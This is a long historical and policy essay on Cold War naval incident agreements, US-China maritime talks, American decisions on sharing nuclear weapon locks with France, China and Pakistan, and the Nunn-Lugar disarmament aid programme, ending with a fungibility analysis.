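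The agreement bans simulated attacks. Crews may not aim guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships and aircraft, launch objects towards them, or light up a ship's bridge. A captain who sees a missile launcher turn towards him cannot tell a drill from an attack, and he may have only seconds to decide. Pilots must take great care near the other side's ships and may not perform aerobatics over them. According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary, each side must also give notice, normally three to five days ahead, of anything that will endanger ships or aircraft, such as a missile test.

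In 1974 the navies adopted a code of short signals that captains can send by flag, light or radio without speaking each other's language. The U.S. Navy's *United States/Russian Federation Incidents at Sea and Dangerous Military Activities Agreements* (2008), an instruction to the fleet, lists them. RT9 followed by 6 means that the sender will cross behind the other ship at a distance of 600 metres. UY1 followed by 120 means that the sender is about to launch or recover aircraft on a course of 120 degrees, so the other captain knows which stretch of sea to keep clear of. PJ3 means that the sender's steering has failed, so the other captain is less likely to mistake the ship's movements for an attempt to ram. The recipient answers ZL1 if he has understood a signal and ZL3 if he has not.

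A protocol signed in May 1973 also bans simulated attacks on civilian ships. This mattered a good deal to Moscow, which had large merchant and fishing fleets around the world and could not protect them everywhere. The agreement covers submarines only while they are on the surface, so its biggest omission was submerged submarines, including those that carried nuclear missiles and those that hunted them.

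### Why there is no minimum distance

The Soviet negotiators wanted the agreement to limit how close ships and aircraft could come to each other, and the Americans refused. After the first round of talks, Kissinger told Nixon in *NSSM on US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Talks* that it had gone well partly because the Soviets had put off the issues the American delegation would not discuss. According to a U.S. Naval Institute article, Moscow accepted general rules of conduct on the promise that the two sides could return to the question of distance.

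Pedrozo, a retired navy captain and law professor, approves of the refusal because he thinks a fixed distance would have restricted American surveillance. A two-mile limit, for example, would have surrounded every Soviet warship with a zone four miles wide that American observers could not enter. A government could also use such limits to push foreign ships away from its coast.

But a general rule to keep a safe distance leaves a lot to the captain's judgement. In February 2017 a Russian attack aircraft passed within 200 yards of the USS *Porter* in the Black Sea at more than 500 knots, fast enough to cover that distance in under a second. American captains have a duty to defend their ships against a show of hostile intent, and it is unclear when a pass like this becomes one. The Naval Institute article suggests that fixed distances might now help, since radar and satellite navigation make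 them easy to measure. Russian officials have continued to raise the subject.

### Complaints between admirals

When an American captain thinks a Russian ship has broken the rules, he reports it at once, and the Navy can raise it with the Russian naval attaché in Washington. A detailed report follows within 15 working days and goes to the annual review. In its instruction, the Navy asks for a chronology with positions and speeds, a reconstruction on a chart and, if possible, film. It advises crews to keep part of their own ship in the picture, because a close-up does not show how far apart the two ships were. It also tells officers not to describe these exchanges with the Russians as diplomatic protests.

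Handling complaints this way kept them small. Naval officers led the delegations, diplomats only advised, and nobody had to admit a mistake in public. Before the first review, in May 1973, Vice Admiral J. P. Weinel told his team not to brag or look for secrets, and to accept that the Russians might sometimes be right. The airline had lost the Soviet delegation's luggage, and when Admiral Vladimir Alekseyev demanded to know where it was, Weinel said the Americans had not finished searching it. *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016) reports that Alekseyev went around Washington telling people how honest Weinel was.

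The meetings also changed what crews did. John Lehman, Ronald Reagan's navy secretary, said in 1983 that when a certain kind of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next review "and those practices stopped." After the Soviets complained, the Americans changed how their fighters flew up alongside Soviet bombers.

The agreement's hardest test came after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979. In April 1980 the USS *Harlan County* was watching a Soviet exercise in the Barents Sea, and the United States counted eight Soviet violations in about two weeks. The next review was due in Moscow on 12 May, and the head of the US Navy considered postponing it. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) recounts how the Pentagon lawyer M. J. Cifrino argued against this. He said that if the review were postponed, Moscow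 might claim that the Americans had broken the agreement and insist on renegotiating it, and that the review was the proper place to complain about what had happened with the *Harlan County*. The American delegation went but refused the lavish social programme. The Soviet officers were offended and kept pointing out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

The meetings also helped the Soviet navy at home. It was the only Soviet service with such a relationship with its American counterpart, which improved its standing against the army. In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, and Soviet ships harassed the Americans and Japanese searching for the wreckage. The United States complained under the agreement and, according to the American fleet commander, the harassment stopped. An American admiral who attended the 1984 review found the Soviet delegation eager to repair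 the damage.

### Did the agreement reduce incidents?

Pedrozo, citing the retired admiral Eric McVadon, writes that incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years of the agreement, but he does not define an incident or explain how they were counted. According to Bogart's review, *Incidents at Sea*, Winkler's book on the subject lists only some 250 hostile encounters, so the two counts must use different definitions. Winkler also describes a substantial fall, but the exact figures are weak evidence.

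If the figure of 100 comes from the bad period just before the signing, some of the later fall might have happened even without the agreement. According to Redden and Saunders, incidents at sea dropped markedly in late 1968 and 1969, partly because Washington had voiced its concern, and then rose again in 1970. Governments could evidently restrain their captains without a treaty, though in this case only temporarily.

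Détente, the easing of relations in the early 1970s, helped the two sides reach an agreement. But if it had been the main cause of the fall in incidents, they should have returned to their old level once détente collapsed. In 1985 Lehman said they were still "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s, and he was a hawk with no obvious reason to exaggerate the success of an agreement with Moscow. Better habits are harder to rule out as a separate cause, because the annual meetings were one of the ways they spread. The agreement probably reduced incidents, mainly by stopping practices that neither government had much reason to defend.

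The agreement did less once governments wanted to send each other signals. War on the Rocks' *Crowded Skies and Turbulent Seas* counts some 2,900 incidents between NATO and Russian forces from 2013 to 2020, with the three-year average rising by more than 60 percent. About 85 percent were interceptions of aircraft, many of which may have been safe, so the total is not comparable with the older figures. The American and Russian navies held a review in Moscow in May 2021, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021). Neither navy seems to have announced another since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, though neither government has said it is leaving the agreement. In March 2023 a Russian fighter hit the propeller of an American drone over the Black Sea.

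### The Black Sea, 1988

On 12 February 1988 the American warships *Yorktown* and *Caron* sailed through Soviet territorial waters off Crimea, and two Soviet warships deliberately bumped them. The Soviet Union required foreign warships to ask permission before entering these waters. The United States held that foreign warships had a right of "innocent passage", meaning they could pass through peacefully without asking, and had sent the ships to assert that right.

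The 1972 agreement did not apply to the collision, because it covered only the high seas. Better seamanship would not have helped, since both crews were carrying out their governments' policies. The navies still discussed the collision at their annual review four months later, and Griffiths credits that conversation with preparing a settlement. In September 1989 the two governments declared that all warships have the right of innocent passage and need neither give notice nor ask permission. Moscow could accept this because its navy now operated worldwide and wanted the same right. A separate agreement on dangerous military activities, signed that June, dealt with some of the risks on land and in territorial waters.

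### American agreements with China

The United States and China signed a Military Maritime Consultative Agreement in January 1998. Like the 1972 agreement, it provides for meetings, but it lacks the earlier agreement's detailed rules. The Americans wanted to use the meetings to work out how ships and aircraft should behave, while the Chinese wanted to discuss wider political and military issues. The agreement did not prevent the 2001 mid-air collision near Hainan, after which American calls went unanswered. Griffiths argues that a version of the 1972 agreement would have given the pilots shared radio frequencies and codes, and their superiors a habit of discussing incidents frankly afterwards.

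Redden and Saunders disagree. They think the existing rules were good enough and that China sometimes chose not to follow them, and the evidence favours their view. Chinese pilots intercepted many American aircraft without trouble, and the two navies worked together professionally against pirates in the Gulf of Aden. The serious incidents happened in China's exclusive economic zone, which extends up to 200 nautical miles from its coast and where Beijing says foreign militaries may not spy. The Congressional Research Service (2017) links incidents in 2001, 2002, 2009, 2013 and 2014 to this dispute. A Chinese officer told Americans that his side cared about its people's safety but cared "about national security more."

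This is why safety rules are less attractive to Beijing. A rule on how a Chinese ship should behave near an American surveillance ship assumes that the American ship may be there, so signing it could look like consent. Safer encounters would also make the surveillance easier to continue. Rules for AI-controlled drones near a foreign coast could meet the same objection. In 1972, by contrast, the American and Soviet navies both spied on each other at sea and wanted to continue.

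China has also used vessels that a navy-to-navy agreement would not cover. In March 2009 two cargo ships, working with three Chinese government vessels, tried to snag the underwater listening cable of the USNS *Impeccable* and then stopped in front of her, forcing her to make an emergency stop.

In 2014 China, the United States and 19 other countries adopted the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea. It gives captains a shared list of English phrases and advises them not to aim weapons or fire-control radar at other ships. The code is not legally binding, according to Naval Technology's *Pacific navies agree to adopt CUES to prevent conflicts*, in which one official said that those intent on causing trouble would do so "no matter what." The code also left the dispute over surveillance unsettled. In 2018 a Chinese destroyer came within about 45 yards of the USS *Decatur* in the South China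 Sea, according to a US Navy figure reported by Good Morning America.

Some Americans do not want a version of the 1972 agreement with China either. Admiral Gary Roughead, then head of the US Navy, said in 2011 that the ordinary rules for preventing collisions were enough. Pedrozo feared that Beijing would use the negotiations to demand limits on surveillance. He also objected that an agreement would treat China's much weaker navy as an equal, but that navy now has more ships than the US Navy.

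In 2012 Redden and Saunders thought China might come to want mutual restraint over the next 10 to 15 years, as its navy sailed farther from home and became easier to harass. The navy has grown as they expected, but Beijing still objects to American surveillance near its coast and still treats the safety talks as something it can withhold. In August 2022 it cancelled them to protest against a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives. The talks resumed in April 2024, and officers from the two sides met again in Hawaii in November 2025.

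## Nuclear locks for France, China and Pakistan

Unlike the Soviet Union, China was eager to have permissive action links (PALs). It asked the United States for them in the early 1980s and kept asking in the 1990s, but Washington refused. Washington also refused to give them to Pakistan, although it spent nearly $100 million helping Pakistan guard its weapons in other ways. American scientists did help France, secretly advising it on its warheads in the 1970s through a method meant to keep them within the law.

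### France and negative guidance

For most of the 1960s, American officials did not want to help the French nuclear programme. According to the Wilson Center's *U.S. Secret Assistance to the French Nuclear Program, 1969-1975*, they had quarrelled with Paris over how to organize the Western alliance, and some feared that French weapons could start an arms race in Western Europe or even trigger a nuclear war. The Nixon administration, by contrast, believed that a more effective French force was in the American interest, and secretly began to help France with missiles, nuclear weapons technology and weapons safety.

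The political scientist Richard Ullman revealed the programme in the magazine *Foreign Policy* in 1989, after interviewing more than 100 former officials. He thought it had begun in 1973, but declassified documents published in *The French Bomb, with Secret U.S. Help* (Burr 2011) place the start in 1970–71.

Officials got around the limits in the Atomic Energy Act with "negative guidance", also known as "20 questions". French scientists described how they planned to build something, and the Americans told them whether they were on the right track, according to a New York Times report reprinted in the USAF Counterproliferation Center's *CPC Outreach Journal* (2007).

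Suppose a French engineer designing a warhead lock tells an American that he plans to mount the switch just under the casing, where technicians can easily reach it. The American says he would not spend more time on that. The engineer returns with a drawing of a switch buried deep in the weapon, and the American says it looks promising. The engineer has learned to put the switch where a thief can't easily reach it, without the American describing a US lock. This example is invented, and much of the real advice concerned other parts of the weapon.

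Yes-or-no answers can convey a lot of information. Each one can rule out half of the remaining possibilities, so twenty answers can pick out one design from about a million. But the person asking has to think of the possibilities first and know which questions would divide them. French scientists could do this because they had been testing nuclear weapons since 1960. A beginner would have learned much less. The method also requires the side asking to describe its own designs, so the Americans learned about French warheads too.

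According to an account on History News Network, American officials circumvented the atomic energy laws to provide this help. The White House replied to Ullman that the help was "entirely consistent" with the Atomic Energy Act. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Shared A-Secrets With France*, the United States and France amended their 1961 cooperation agreement in 1985 to allow exchanges of some classified information on safety, security and reliability. The amendment weakens the White House's defence for the 1970s, because the two governments would hardly have needed it if the original agreement had already covered such exchanges.

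France confirmed in 1989 that it had received American help, but its defence ministry insisted that its nuclear forces did not depend on "foreign technologies", according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1989). Negative guidance made that claim easier to defend, because French engineers designed and built the weapons themselves.

### China's requests

The first known Chinese request for PALs came from scientists at Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site. They made it to Harold Agnew, who directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory until 1979 and went to Lop Nur as a private citizen in the early 1980s, the first Westerner to visit. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recounts that Agnew took the request back to Washington. Officials at the Department of Energy, which oversees the American weapons laboratories, said the Nuclear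 Nonproliferation Treaty did not allow such help, a position Agnew thought very short-sighted.

In June 1989 the Chinese leadership sent the army to clear protesters from around Tiananmen Square in Beijing, and soldiers killed many of them. Chinese weapons scientists later told an American visitor, Danny Stillman, that the crisis had split the military and shown them the danger of someone seizing nuclear weapons without authority. PALs would have kept those weapons under the control of the leaders who had ordered the crackdown.

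Stillman was an unusual person to confide in because he had led the intelligence division at Los Alamos from 1978 to 1992, as he told an American court in *Declaration of Danny B. Stillman* (Stillman, 2001). He made nine trips to China between the spring of 1990 and the summer of 1999, some of them after he retired. He told the Washington Post's Steve Coll, in *The Man Inside China's Bomb Labs* (Coll, 2001), that the Chinese asked for PALs on every trip. They said they would accept an older type, which would make Chinese bombs safer without endangering American ones.

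China was trying to repair relations with the United States after the massacre, so its requests may have been partly a bid for goodwill. But it had first asked for the locks when relations were good, which suggests that it really wanted them. Kurt Campbell, a Pentagon official under Bill Clinton, also thought the Chinese were sincere.

American experts also worried about safety problems in Chinese weapons that PALs would not have fixed. Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, and his colleagues wrote in 1994 that China had built its arsenal mainly to be reliable and depended on careful handling to prevent accidents. The weapons apparently were not "one-point safe", so a detonation starting at a single point in the ordinary explosive might have produced a significant nuclear yield. They also seemed to lack the less sensitive explosives that better withstand accidents.

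### Why Washington refused

Officials in the Clinton administration feared that PALs would improve Chinese warheads and reveal how American systems worked, according to the report reprinted by the USAF Counterproliferation Center. An engineer who has studied one American lock may find it easier to bypass another. The offer to accept an older type of lock partly addressed this worry. But helping to fit even an old lock would probably have led to questions about the rest of the warhead, as it would have with the Soviet Union.

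Chinese scientists were still improving their warheads. In October 1994 Hecker visited China's main weapons laboratory at Mianyang, where his hosts wanted to discuss making weapons safer and more secure. That week, China carried out a nuclear test at Lop Nur without telling him. Hecker later learned that the test had demonstrated principles for more advanced warheads, which eventually allowed China to put several on one missile.

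American officials learned a great deal from these contacts. Stillman photographed weapons facilities, collected the names of more than 2,000 scientists and reported to American intelligence after each trip. Hecker writes that the Chinese knew that three of the five Americans who visited in 1990 worked on foreign intelligence. The Chinese let them in anyway, partly because they were proud of what they had built and wanted to see how the American laboratories worked.

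Critics of the exchanges still thought China gained more from them. Gary Schmitt, a former White House intelligence analyst, told Coll that there was no way to hold them without "showing your hand".

The refusal may not have kept PALs out of Chinese weapons. Coll reports that China had turned to Russia for the technology by the mid-1990s. Hecker is less certain. In 1994 his group wrote only that Russia might have helped. A later review of Russian publications found extensive cooperation on weapons science but little mention of safety or security. If Russia did supply the locks, the United States protected its secrets but lost the chance to learn how well China controlled its weapons.

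### What the laboratories shared

In February 1994 five people connected with the Chinese weapons programme toured the three American weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. They included General Qian Shaojun, a senior official in the programme, and Hu Side, who soon became head of the Mianyang laboratory. They also asked to see the Nevada Test Site, since Americans had been to China's test site at Lop Nur, but the Department of Energy refused.

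Hecker wanted the two countries' laboratories to work together on basic science first and then on more sensitive subjects, including weapons safety. The State Department approved a narrower programme limited to nonproliferation and safeguarding nuclear material, and a panel from six parts of the government supervised it. Hecker recalls that most of Washington was worried about Chinese spying and about China's possible links to the missile and nuclear programmes of Pakistan and North Korea.

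The Americans therefore taught the Chinese how to guard and track nuclear material. One technique measures the plutonium or uranium in a container without opening it, so inspectors can check whether any is missing. Chinese specialists had been coming to American laboratories to study such methods since the 1980s. The two sides held five major workshops in the new programme's first two years, and in June 1998 they spent a week in Beijing demonstrating a complete system of guards, sensors and accounting.

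This training dealt with a different danger from the one the Chinese had described after Tiananmen. An accurate inventory can reveal that an employee has stolen plutonium, but it will not stop an officer from using a bomb in his custody.

### The Cox Report

In 1995 a Chinese informant walked into a CIA office in Taiwan with evidence that China had obtained details of several American warheads, including the W-88, used on submarine missiles. In October 1998 the case was taken up by a House of Representatives committee, led by Christopher Cox, that was already investigating whether American satellite companies had helped Chinese missile builders. Its report, published in May 1999, concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American thermonuclear weapons.

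The Chinese government denied it. In front of television cameras, the government had a professional web surfer download technical details of American warheads from a U.S. website (Laris, 1999, *Chinese Surfer Downloads U.S. Nuclear Data*). Hu Side told Stillman that China had not needed American help to make its warheads smaller.

An expert panel under Admiral David Jeremiah took a middle position. It found that China had obtained classified information by spying, but had more likely used it to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. The panel also urged the government to assess the value of the laboratory contacts, which it said could help with safety and control.

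The informant's documents cannot have come from the joint workshops, which began only in 1996, but Chinese scientists had been visiting American laboratories since the 1970s. Hecker says nobody has proved the accusations of Chinese spying at Los Alamos, though he has a personal stake because he ran the laboratory.

American agencies now discouraged contact, and the Chinese government broke off all dealings with the Department of Energy's laboratories for several years. When the Americans tried to revive the programme in 2003, General Qian asked for a letter stating that the past cooperation had been "legal and mutually beneficial". Linton Brooks, who ran the American weapons complex, could get officials in Washington to agree to "legal" but not to "beneficial".

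Hu explained to Hecker why Qian would not give way. The Chinese press had widely reported the accusations, and even friends and relatives of China's weapons pioneers came to believe the pioneers had copied American work. The Chinese scientists wanted the United States to help restore their reputations. American officials did not want to contradict a report that many in their own party believed.

Cooperation with China's civilian nuclear agencies did resume. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, for example, the two countries improved security at 11 facilities that held radioactive material. Hecker believes these efforts improved security at weapons sites as well, but he admits the Americans do not know how many of the methods the weapons programme adopted.

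### Aid to Pakistan

After Pakistan tested its first nuclear weapons in May 1998, the Clinton administration considered sharing security techniques but still hoped to persuade Pakistan to give the weapons up. Providing locks would have signalled that Washington accepted Pakistan as a nuclear power, and might have led other countries to expect similar help. A country is unlikely to build a bomb to obtain American locks, but the objection to providing them made sense while the administration was still trying to reverse Pakistan's programme.

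By 2001 this objection was weaker, because the Bush administration had given up hope of reversing Pakistan's programme. As the administration prepared to invade Afghanistan after the attacks of 11 September, some officials feared that the Taliban would try to seize Pakistani weapons. Nuclear experts in the government wanted to offer Pakistan PALs. Other officials feared that the locks would teach Pakistan too much about American weapons, and lawyers concluded that sharing the locks would be illegal.

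The administration instead set up a classified programme of basic security aid and had spent nearly $100 million on it by 2007. Much of this paid for fences, surveillance systems and equipment for tracking nuclear material. Fox News' *U.S. Is Secretly Helping Pakistan Guard Nuclear Arms* also lists helicopters, night-vision goggles and radiation detectors. Pakistani personnel trained in the United States, and the programme paid for a training centre in Pakistan that was still far from ready in 2007, according to Reuters' *U.S. helps Pakistan protect nuclear arms*. Foreign Policy In Focus' *How Not to Handle Nuclear Security* quotes an earlier newspaper report that put spending on equipment at only "tens of millions of dollars", which may have left out training and construction.

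A former American official involved in the programme said that "you are never sure what you really accomplished." Pakistan often would not show the Americans where or how it used the equipment, because it did not want to reveal where its weapons were or how much bomb-grade material it was making.

In Dawn's *N-weapons security report distorted* (2007), Pakistan's foreign ministry played down the help, calling the New York Times report exaggerated and describing the cooperation as an effort to learn from other countries' best practices. It said Pakistan had always made clear how far the cooperation could go.

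### Did the treaty forbid locks?

The Nonproliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-weapon states to help non-nuclear-weapon states make or acquire nuclear weapons. It counts a country as a nuclear-weapon state only if it exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which France and China had done but Pakistan had not. The treaty was therefore a poor reason for refusing the Chinese request that Agnew brought back. American secrecy laws were still an obstacle, but Washington had used negative guidance to help France despite those laws. It could have tried the same with China, so the refusal probably had more to do with American distrust than with the law.

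The legal case against helping Pakistan was stronger. A lock inside a warhead is arguably part of the weapon, and it may make a government more willing to deploy that weapon. Supporters of sharing could answer that Pakistan already had nuclear weapons and that a lock only prevents people from using them. Agnew called another common objection, that PALs were classified, "nonsense". He thought the United States should help any country that acquired the bomb, and he named India, Pakistan, China and even Iran.

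The government's lawyers also found that even protective equipment for Pakistan's weapons programme would break American and international law, yet the administration paid for fences and sensors. It seems to have been willing to help with security outside the weapon but not inside it. That may have been a reasonable compromise, but it shows that the law left officials some room to choose.

### Readiness and hidden switches

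RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) gives another reason for the refusal. American policymakers feared that better control over launches would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness, which could increase the overall danger.

Opponents had made a similar argument about the Soviet Union in the 1960s, but it applied better to Pakistan. By most accounts, Pakistan kept its warheads apart from its missiles at the time, which already made unauthorized use difficult. A coded lock is most useful on an assembled weapon, so it would have removed one reason for keeping the parts separate. With India next door, Pakistan might also have had only minutes in a crisis to decide whether to use its weapons. The New York Times report reprinted by the USAF Counterproliferation Center does not mention this fear, so it is unclear how much the fear mattered.

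RAND also argues that a lack of earlier contact between experts made it harder to help China and Pakistan. This is plausible for Pakistan but less convincing for China, since American and Chinese nuclear scientists had been visiting each other for more than ten years before the Clinton administration refused to share PALs. This contact had made the scientists more willing to cooperate but had not reassured officials in Washington.

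Pakistan had its own reason to refuse American locks, since it suspected that they might contain a hidden "kill switch" that would let the United States disable its weapons. A kill switch would be hard to rule out, because an engineer can easily check that a lock opens with the right code, but not that nothing else will make it fail. Suppose a lock takes a 12-digit code, and its maker has secretly added a second code that disables the weapon. Even on a test copy that allowed unlimited tries, checking all 10¹² codes at one per second would take about 31,700 years. The trigger could also be a radio signal, which testing codes would not reveal.

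The Soviet Union had avoided a similar dependence in 1963 by making its own key tapes for the hotline. Pakistan could likewise have built its own locks with negative guidance from American scientists. But it would have had to describe its warheads to the Americans, and its officers already suspected that the real aim of the American programme was to find the weapons and, if necessary, disable them. China was more open to American visitors and more eager for the locks. There is no sign that it worried about a kill switch, and an older mechanical lock would have been easier to inspect than one with a microprocessor.

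American fears therefore decided the outcome for China. Washington did not offer Pakistan American-made locks because it had legal objections and feared revealing secrets. Pakistan would probably have refused them anyway, since it would not show the Americans where it had put their surveillance equipment.

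## Nunn-Lugar aid, and whether it freed Russian money for weapons

The United States would not give China or Pakistan locks for their warheads, but it spent billions of dollars securing and dismantling former Soviet weapons through the Nunn-Lugar programme, which Congress created in 1991. The aid helped rid Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan of nuclear weapons and paid for the destruction of many missiles, bombers and submarines in Russia. Critics complained from the start that it also saved Moscow money that the Russian military could spend on new weapons.

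### How the law came about

By the autumn of 1991, after the failed coup against Mikhail Gorbachev, Soviet republics were breaking away with nuclear weapons on their soil. Gorbachev asked the West to help dismantle weapons. Sam Nunn, the Democrat who chaired the Senate's armed services committee, and Les Aspin, his counterpart in the House, first proposed a $1 billion package that included humanitarian aid. They withdrew it in November because few members of Congress wanted to vote for foreign aid during a recession. Nunn then worked with Richard Lugar, a Republican, on a smaller measure focused on weapons.

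Joseph Biden, then a senator, argued that the United States would be "assisting ourselves" by keeping such weapons from terrorists. Malcolm Wallop, a Republican from Wyoming, saw the measure as just foreign aid to an enemy, and argued that it would let Moscow reinvest its own resources in military hardware. The Arms Control Association's *Nunn-Lugar at 15* records both arguments. The Senate approved the measure 86 to 8.

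Congress put the aid provisions into the *Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty Implementation Act of 1991*, which otherwise dealt mainly with giving surplus American tanks and artillery to NATO allies. The act listed three dangers: that Soviet weapons would end up in unsafe hands as the Soviet Union changed, that someone would seize, steal, sell or use them, and that weapons or know-how would leave Soviet territory. It took effect on 12 December. The Soviet Union dissolved two weeks later, but the act already extended the aid to "any successor entities".

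The president could take up to $400 million for the aid from the existing defence budget, though not from money the forces needed for training or maintenance. He had to give Congress 15 days' notice before committing any of it. He could ask the recipients to repay the aid in oil or other raw materials.

Funding the programme from other military accounts slowed it. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1994) that officials had lost the use of $212 million because they did not transfer it within two years. The recipients also caused delays. Ukraine took nearly a year to sign an agreement on dismantling missiles, which held up $135 million.

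### Six conditions

No country could receive help with destroying weapons until the president had certified to Congress that it was committed to:

1. investing substantially in the destruction of its own weapons;
2. forgoing military modernization beyond "legitimate defense requirements", and not replacing the weapons of mass destruction it destroyed;
3. keeping the nuclear material from destroyed warheads out of new ones;
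4. helping the United States verify the destruction;
5. complying with arms control agreements;
6. observing human rights, including the protection of minorities.

The second condition was meant to answer Wallop, but it was weak. Congress did not define legitimate defence requirements, and the president had to vouch only for a government's commitment. He also had a reason to be lenient because he wanted the work to continue. The third condition was hard to check, since Russia would not let Americans take part in dismantling its warheads.

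U.S. presidents certified Russia throughout the 1990s, including during its first war in Chechnya, when Russian forces bombed Grozny, and while it was developing a new intercontinental missile, the Topol-M. Belarus lost its certification in 1997 because of its human rights record, but the last warheads had left the country a few months earlier, so the United States risked little by ending the aid.

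In 2002 George W. Bush's administration declined to certify Russia because it doubted that Moscow was complying with the treaties on chemical and biological weapons. New projects stopped for several months. Congress then allowed the president to waive the conditions, and Bush did. The amended text of the aid provisions, the *Soviet Nuclear Threat Reduction Act of 1991*, shows that Congress repealed the conditions in 2007.

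In the debate over funding for 1997, some House members tried to tighten the conditions on the aid by linking it to other aspects of Russia's military and foreign policy. Their opponents replied that Russia would refuse the aid, keep its weapons and continue the policies Americans disliked. The Congressional Research Service's *Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Programs* (2003) notes that Congress left these links out of the final law. The opponents were probably right. Americans were at least as worried about loose warheads as Russians were, so withholding the aid that helped guard them would have hurt both sides.

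### What the money paid for

By 1996 the Pentagon had told Congress how it planned to use $1.5 billion. According to GAO, 45 percent was for destroying missiles, bombers and launchers, and 28 percent for controlling nuclear weapons and materials. Another 15 percent was for demilitarization, which included converting arms factories to civilian work. Five percent was for chemical weapons, and the rest was for other purposes.

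The Pentagon sent equipment and hired contractors instead of handing over cash. For transport, it supplied 4,000 armoured blankets to protect warheads and 115 kits to make Russian railcars safer. It had first planned to send surplus American railcars, but they were hard to adapt to Russian railways. Developing the kits took about two years. The Russians removed the fire-suppression equipment from the order because it made the cars too heavy.

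The blankets began to arrive only after Russia had withdrawn the short-range warheads from the other republics. Russia then used the blankets when it brought some 600 strategic warheads back from Ukraine.

The United States agreed to help Russia build a large facility at Mayak, in the Urals, to store the nuclear material from dismantled warheads. The estimated cost rose from $315 million in 1993 to $677 million in 1995. Progress was slow on both sides. The Russians changed the design without telling the Americans, which made about 30 percent of the American design work irrelevant, and one of the American storage containers failed its tests.

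Much of the dismantling aid was ordinary industrial equipment such as cranes, cutting tools and tanks for rocket fuel. Ukraine also needed housing, because by law it had to house officers who left the missile forces. Its officials warned that a shortage could slow the dismantling, so the Pentagon planned to provide 428 homes. In 1996 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cited officers' housing as an example of how far the programme had strayed from its purpose. The criticism seems unfair if the officers' jobs were to look after the missiles.

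The programme also paid scientists. In 1994 the International Science and Technology Center opened in Moscow with money from the United States, Europe and Japan. It awarded grants for civilian research to people who had worked on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. American and Russian laboratories also worked together on guarding and monitoring warheads.

By 2003 Congress had authorized more than $6.4 billion for all such programmes in the former Soviet Union, according to GAO, and spending continued for another decade. The sums were small by American defence standards. The Arms Control Association's *Nunn Lugar's Unfinished Agenda* points out that the first seven years cost less than one year of missile defence research.

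### What the programme achieved

Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up all the nuclear weapons on their territory. Kazakhstan was free of them in 1995, and Belarus and Ukraine in 1996, according to *DoD Helps Create Nuclear-Free Nations* (Kozaryn, 1997).

The aid mattered most in Ukraine, which had 176 missiles and silos to dismantle and lacked the means to do it. GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995) reports that Ukrainian officials said they could not continue without American help. The first deliveries were mobile cranes, trucks, fuel, tyres and batteries. By April 1995 Ukraine had sent about 700 warheads to Russia, 40 percent of its total. The bargain also gave Ukraine fuel for its power stations and a promise from Russia, the United States and Britain to respect its borders, a promise Russia broke in 2014.

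Some of the money went towards flying 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from Kazakhstan to the United States in 1994. That was enough for about two dozen bombs, and the United States considered it at risk of falling into the wrong hands.

The results in Russia are harder to judge. By 2012 the Pentagon had counted more than 7,600 warheads deactivated and more than 900 intercontinental missiles destroyed across the whole programme. A deactivated warhead has been taken off its missile but may still exist. Russia was also scrapping weapons under its treaties with the United States, so some of these reductions would have happened without the aid.

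In 1995, GAO auditors questioned the Pentagon's claims about the programme's contribution to disarmament. Officials had said that it contributed to eliminating some 630 launchers and bombers since the Soviet collapse. But Russia had destroyed more than 400 of them by July 1994, and the first American dismantling equipment did not arrive until that September. The Pentagon also said that the Russians were "today" cutting up bombers with American guillotine shears, but the shears had not yet been used on any bombers.

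The Pentagon and the State Department answered that the auditors were ignoring the programme's political effect, since the promise of aid had helped persuade governments to give up weapons before any equipment arrived. GAO did not dispute this, but it had asked how many weapons the equipment itself had destroyed, and officials admitted that they might never be able to say. The claim of a political effect is believable for Ukraine, which was still deciding what to do with its weapons, but less so for Russia, which had already agreed to the cuts.

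### How Russia ended most of the cooperation

Russia began to withdraw in 2010, while relations with Washington were still fairly good, when it announced that it would leave the Moscow science centre. WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation's Greatest Advocates* links the decision to the declining political influence of Russian scientists, who had been the programme's strongest supporters in Moscow. The centre later moved to Kazakhstan.

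In October 2012 Russia said it would not renew the 1992 agreement under which the Pentagon worked on its territory. The agreement exempted American contractors from Russian taxes and from liability for accidents. Russia had accepted these terms when it was nearly bankrupt, but it could now afford to do much of the work itself and disliked being treated as a recipient of aid. The agreement expired in June 2013. A narrower arrangement allowed work on nuclear security to continue, but American help with destroying Russian missiles, bombers and chemical weapons ended.

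Russia's seizure of Crimea in March 2014 damaged the remaining cooperation. The United States suspended some joint nuclear work, and that December Russian officials told the Americans that from the start of 2015 they would accept almost no more help guarding nuclear material in Russia. Congress had also turned against funding that help. A few projects survived, including work to return weapons-grade uranium from research reactors in other countries.

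### How aid can free money

Wallop's objection depends on fungibility, or how much of its own money Russia could spend elsewhere because of the aid. Suppose Russia would have spent 30 units on securing its weapons without any help, and the United States gives it 40 for that purpose. If Russia then spends none of its own money on security, total security spending rises from 30 to 40, so the aid has added 10 to security and freed 30 for other things. If Russia still spends its own 30, the total is 70, and the aid has freed nothing.

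More generally, let *b* be what Russia would have spent on security without aid, *a* the aid, and *s* what Russia spends with it. The aid frees *b* − *s* of Russian money and adds *a* + *s* − *b* to total security spending. These amounts always sum to *a*, so each unit of aid either frees a unit of Russian money or adds a unit to security spending. The split depends on *b*, as the table shows for aid of 40. The table is based on the assumption that Russia never lets total security spending fall below what it would have spent without aid.

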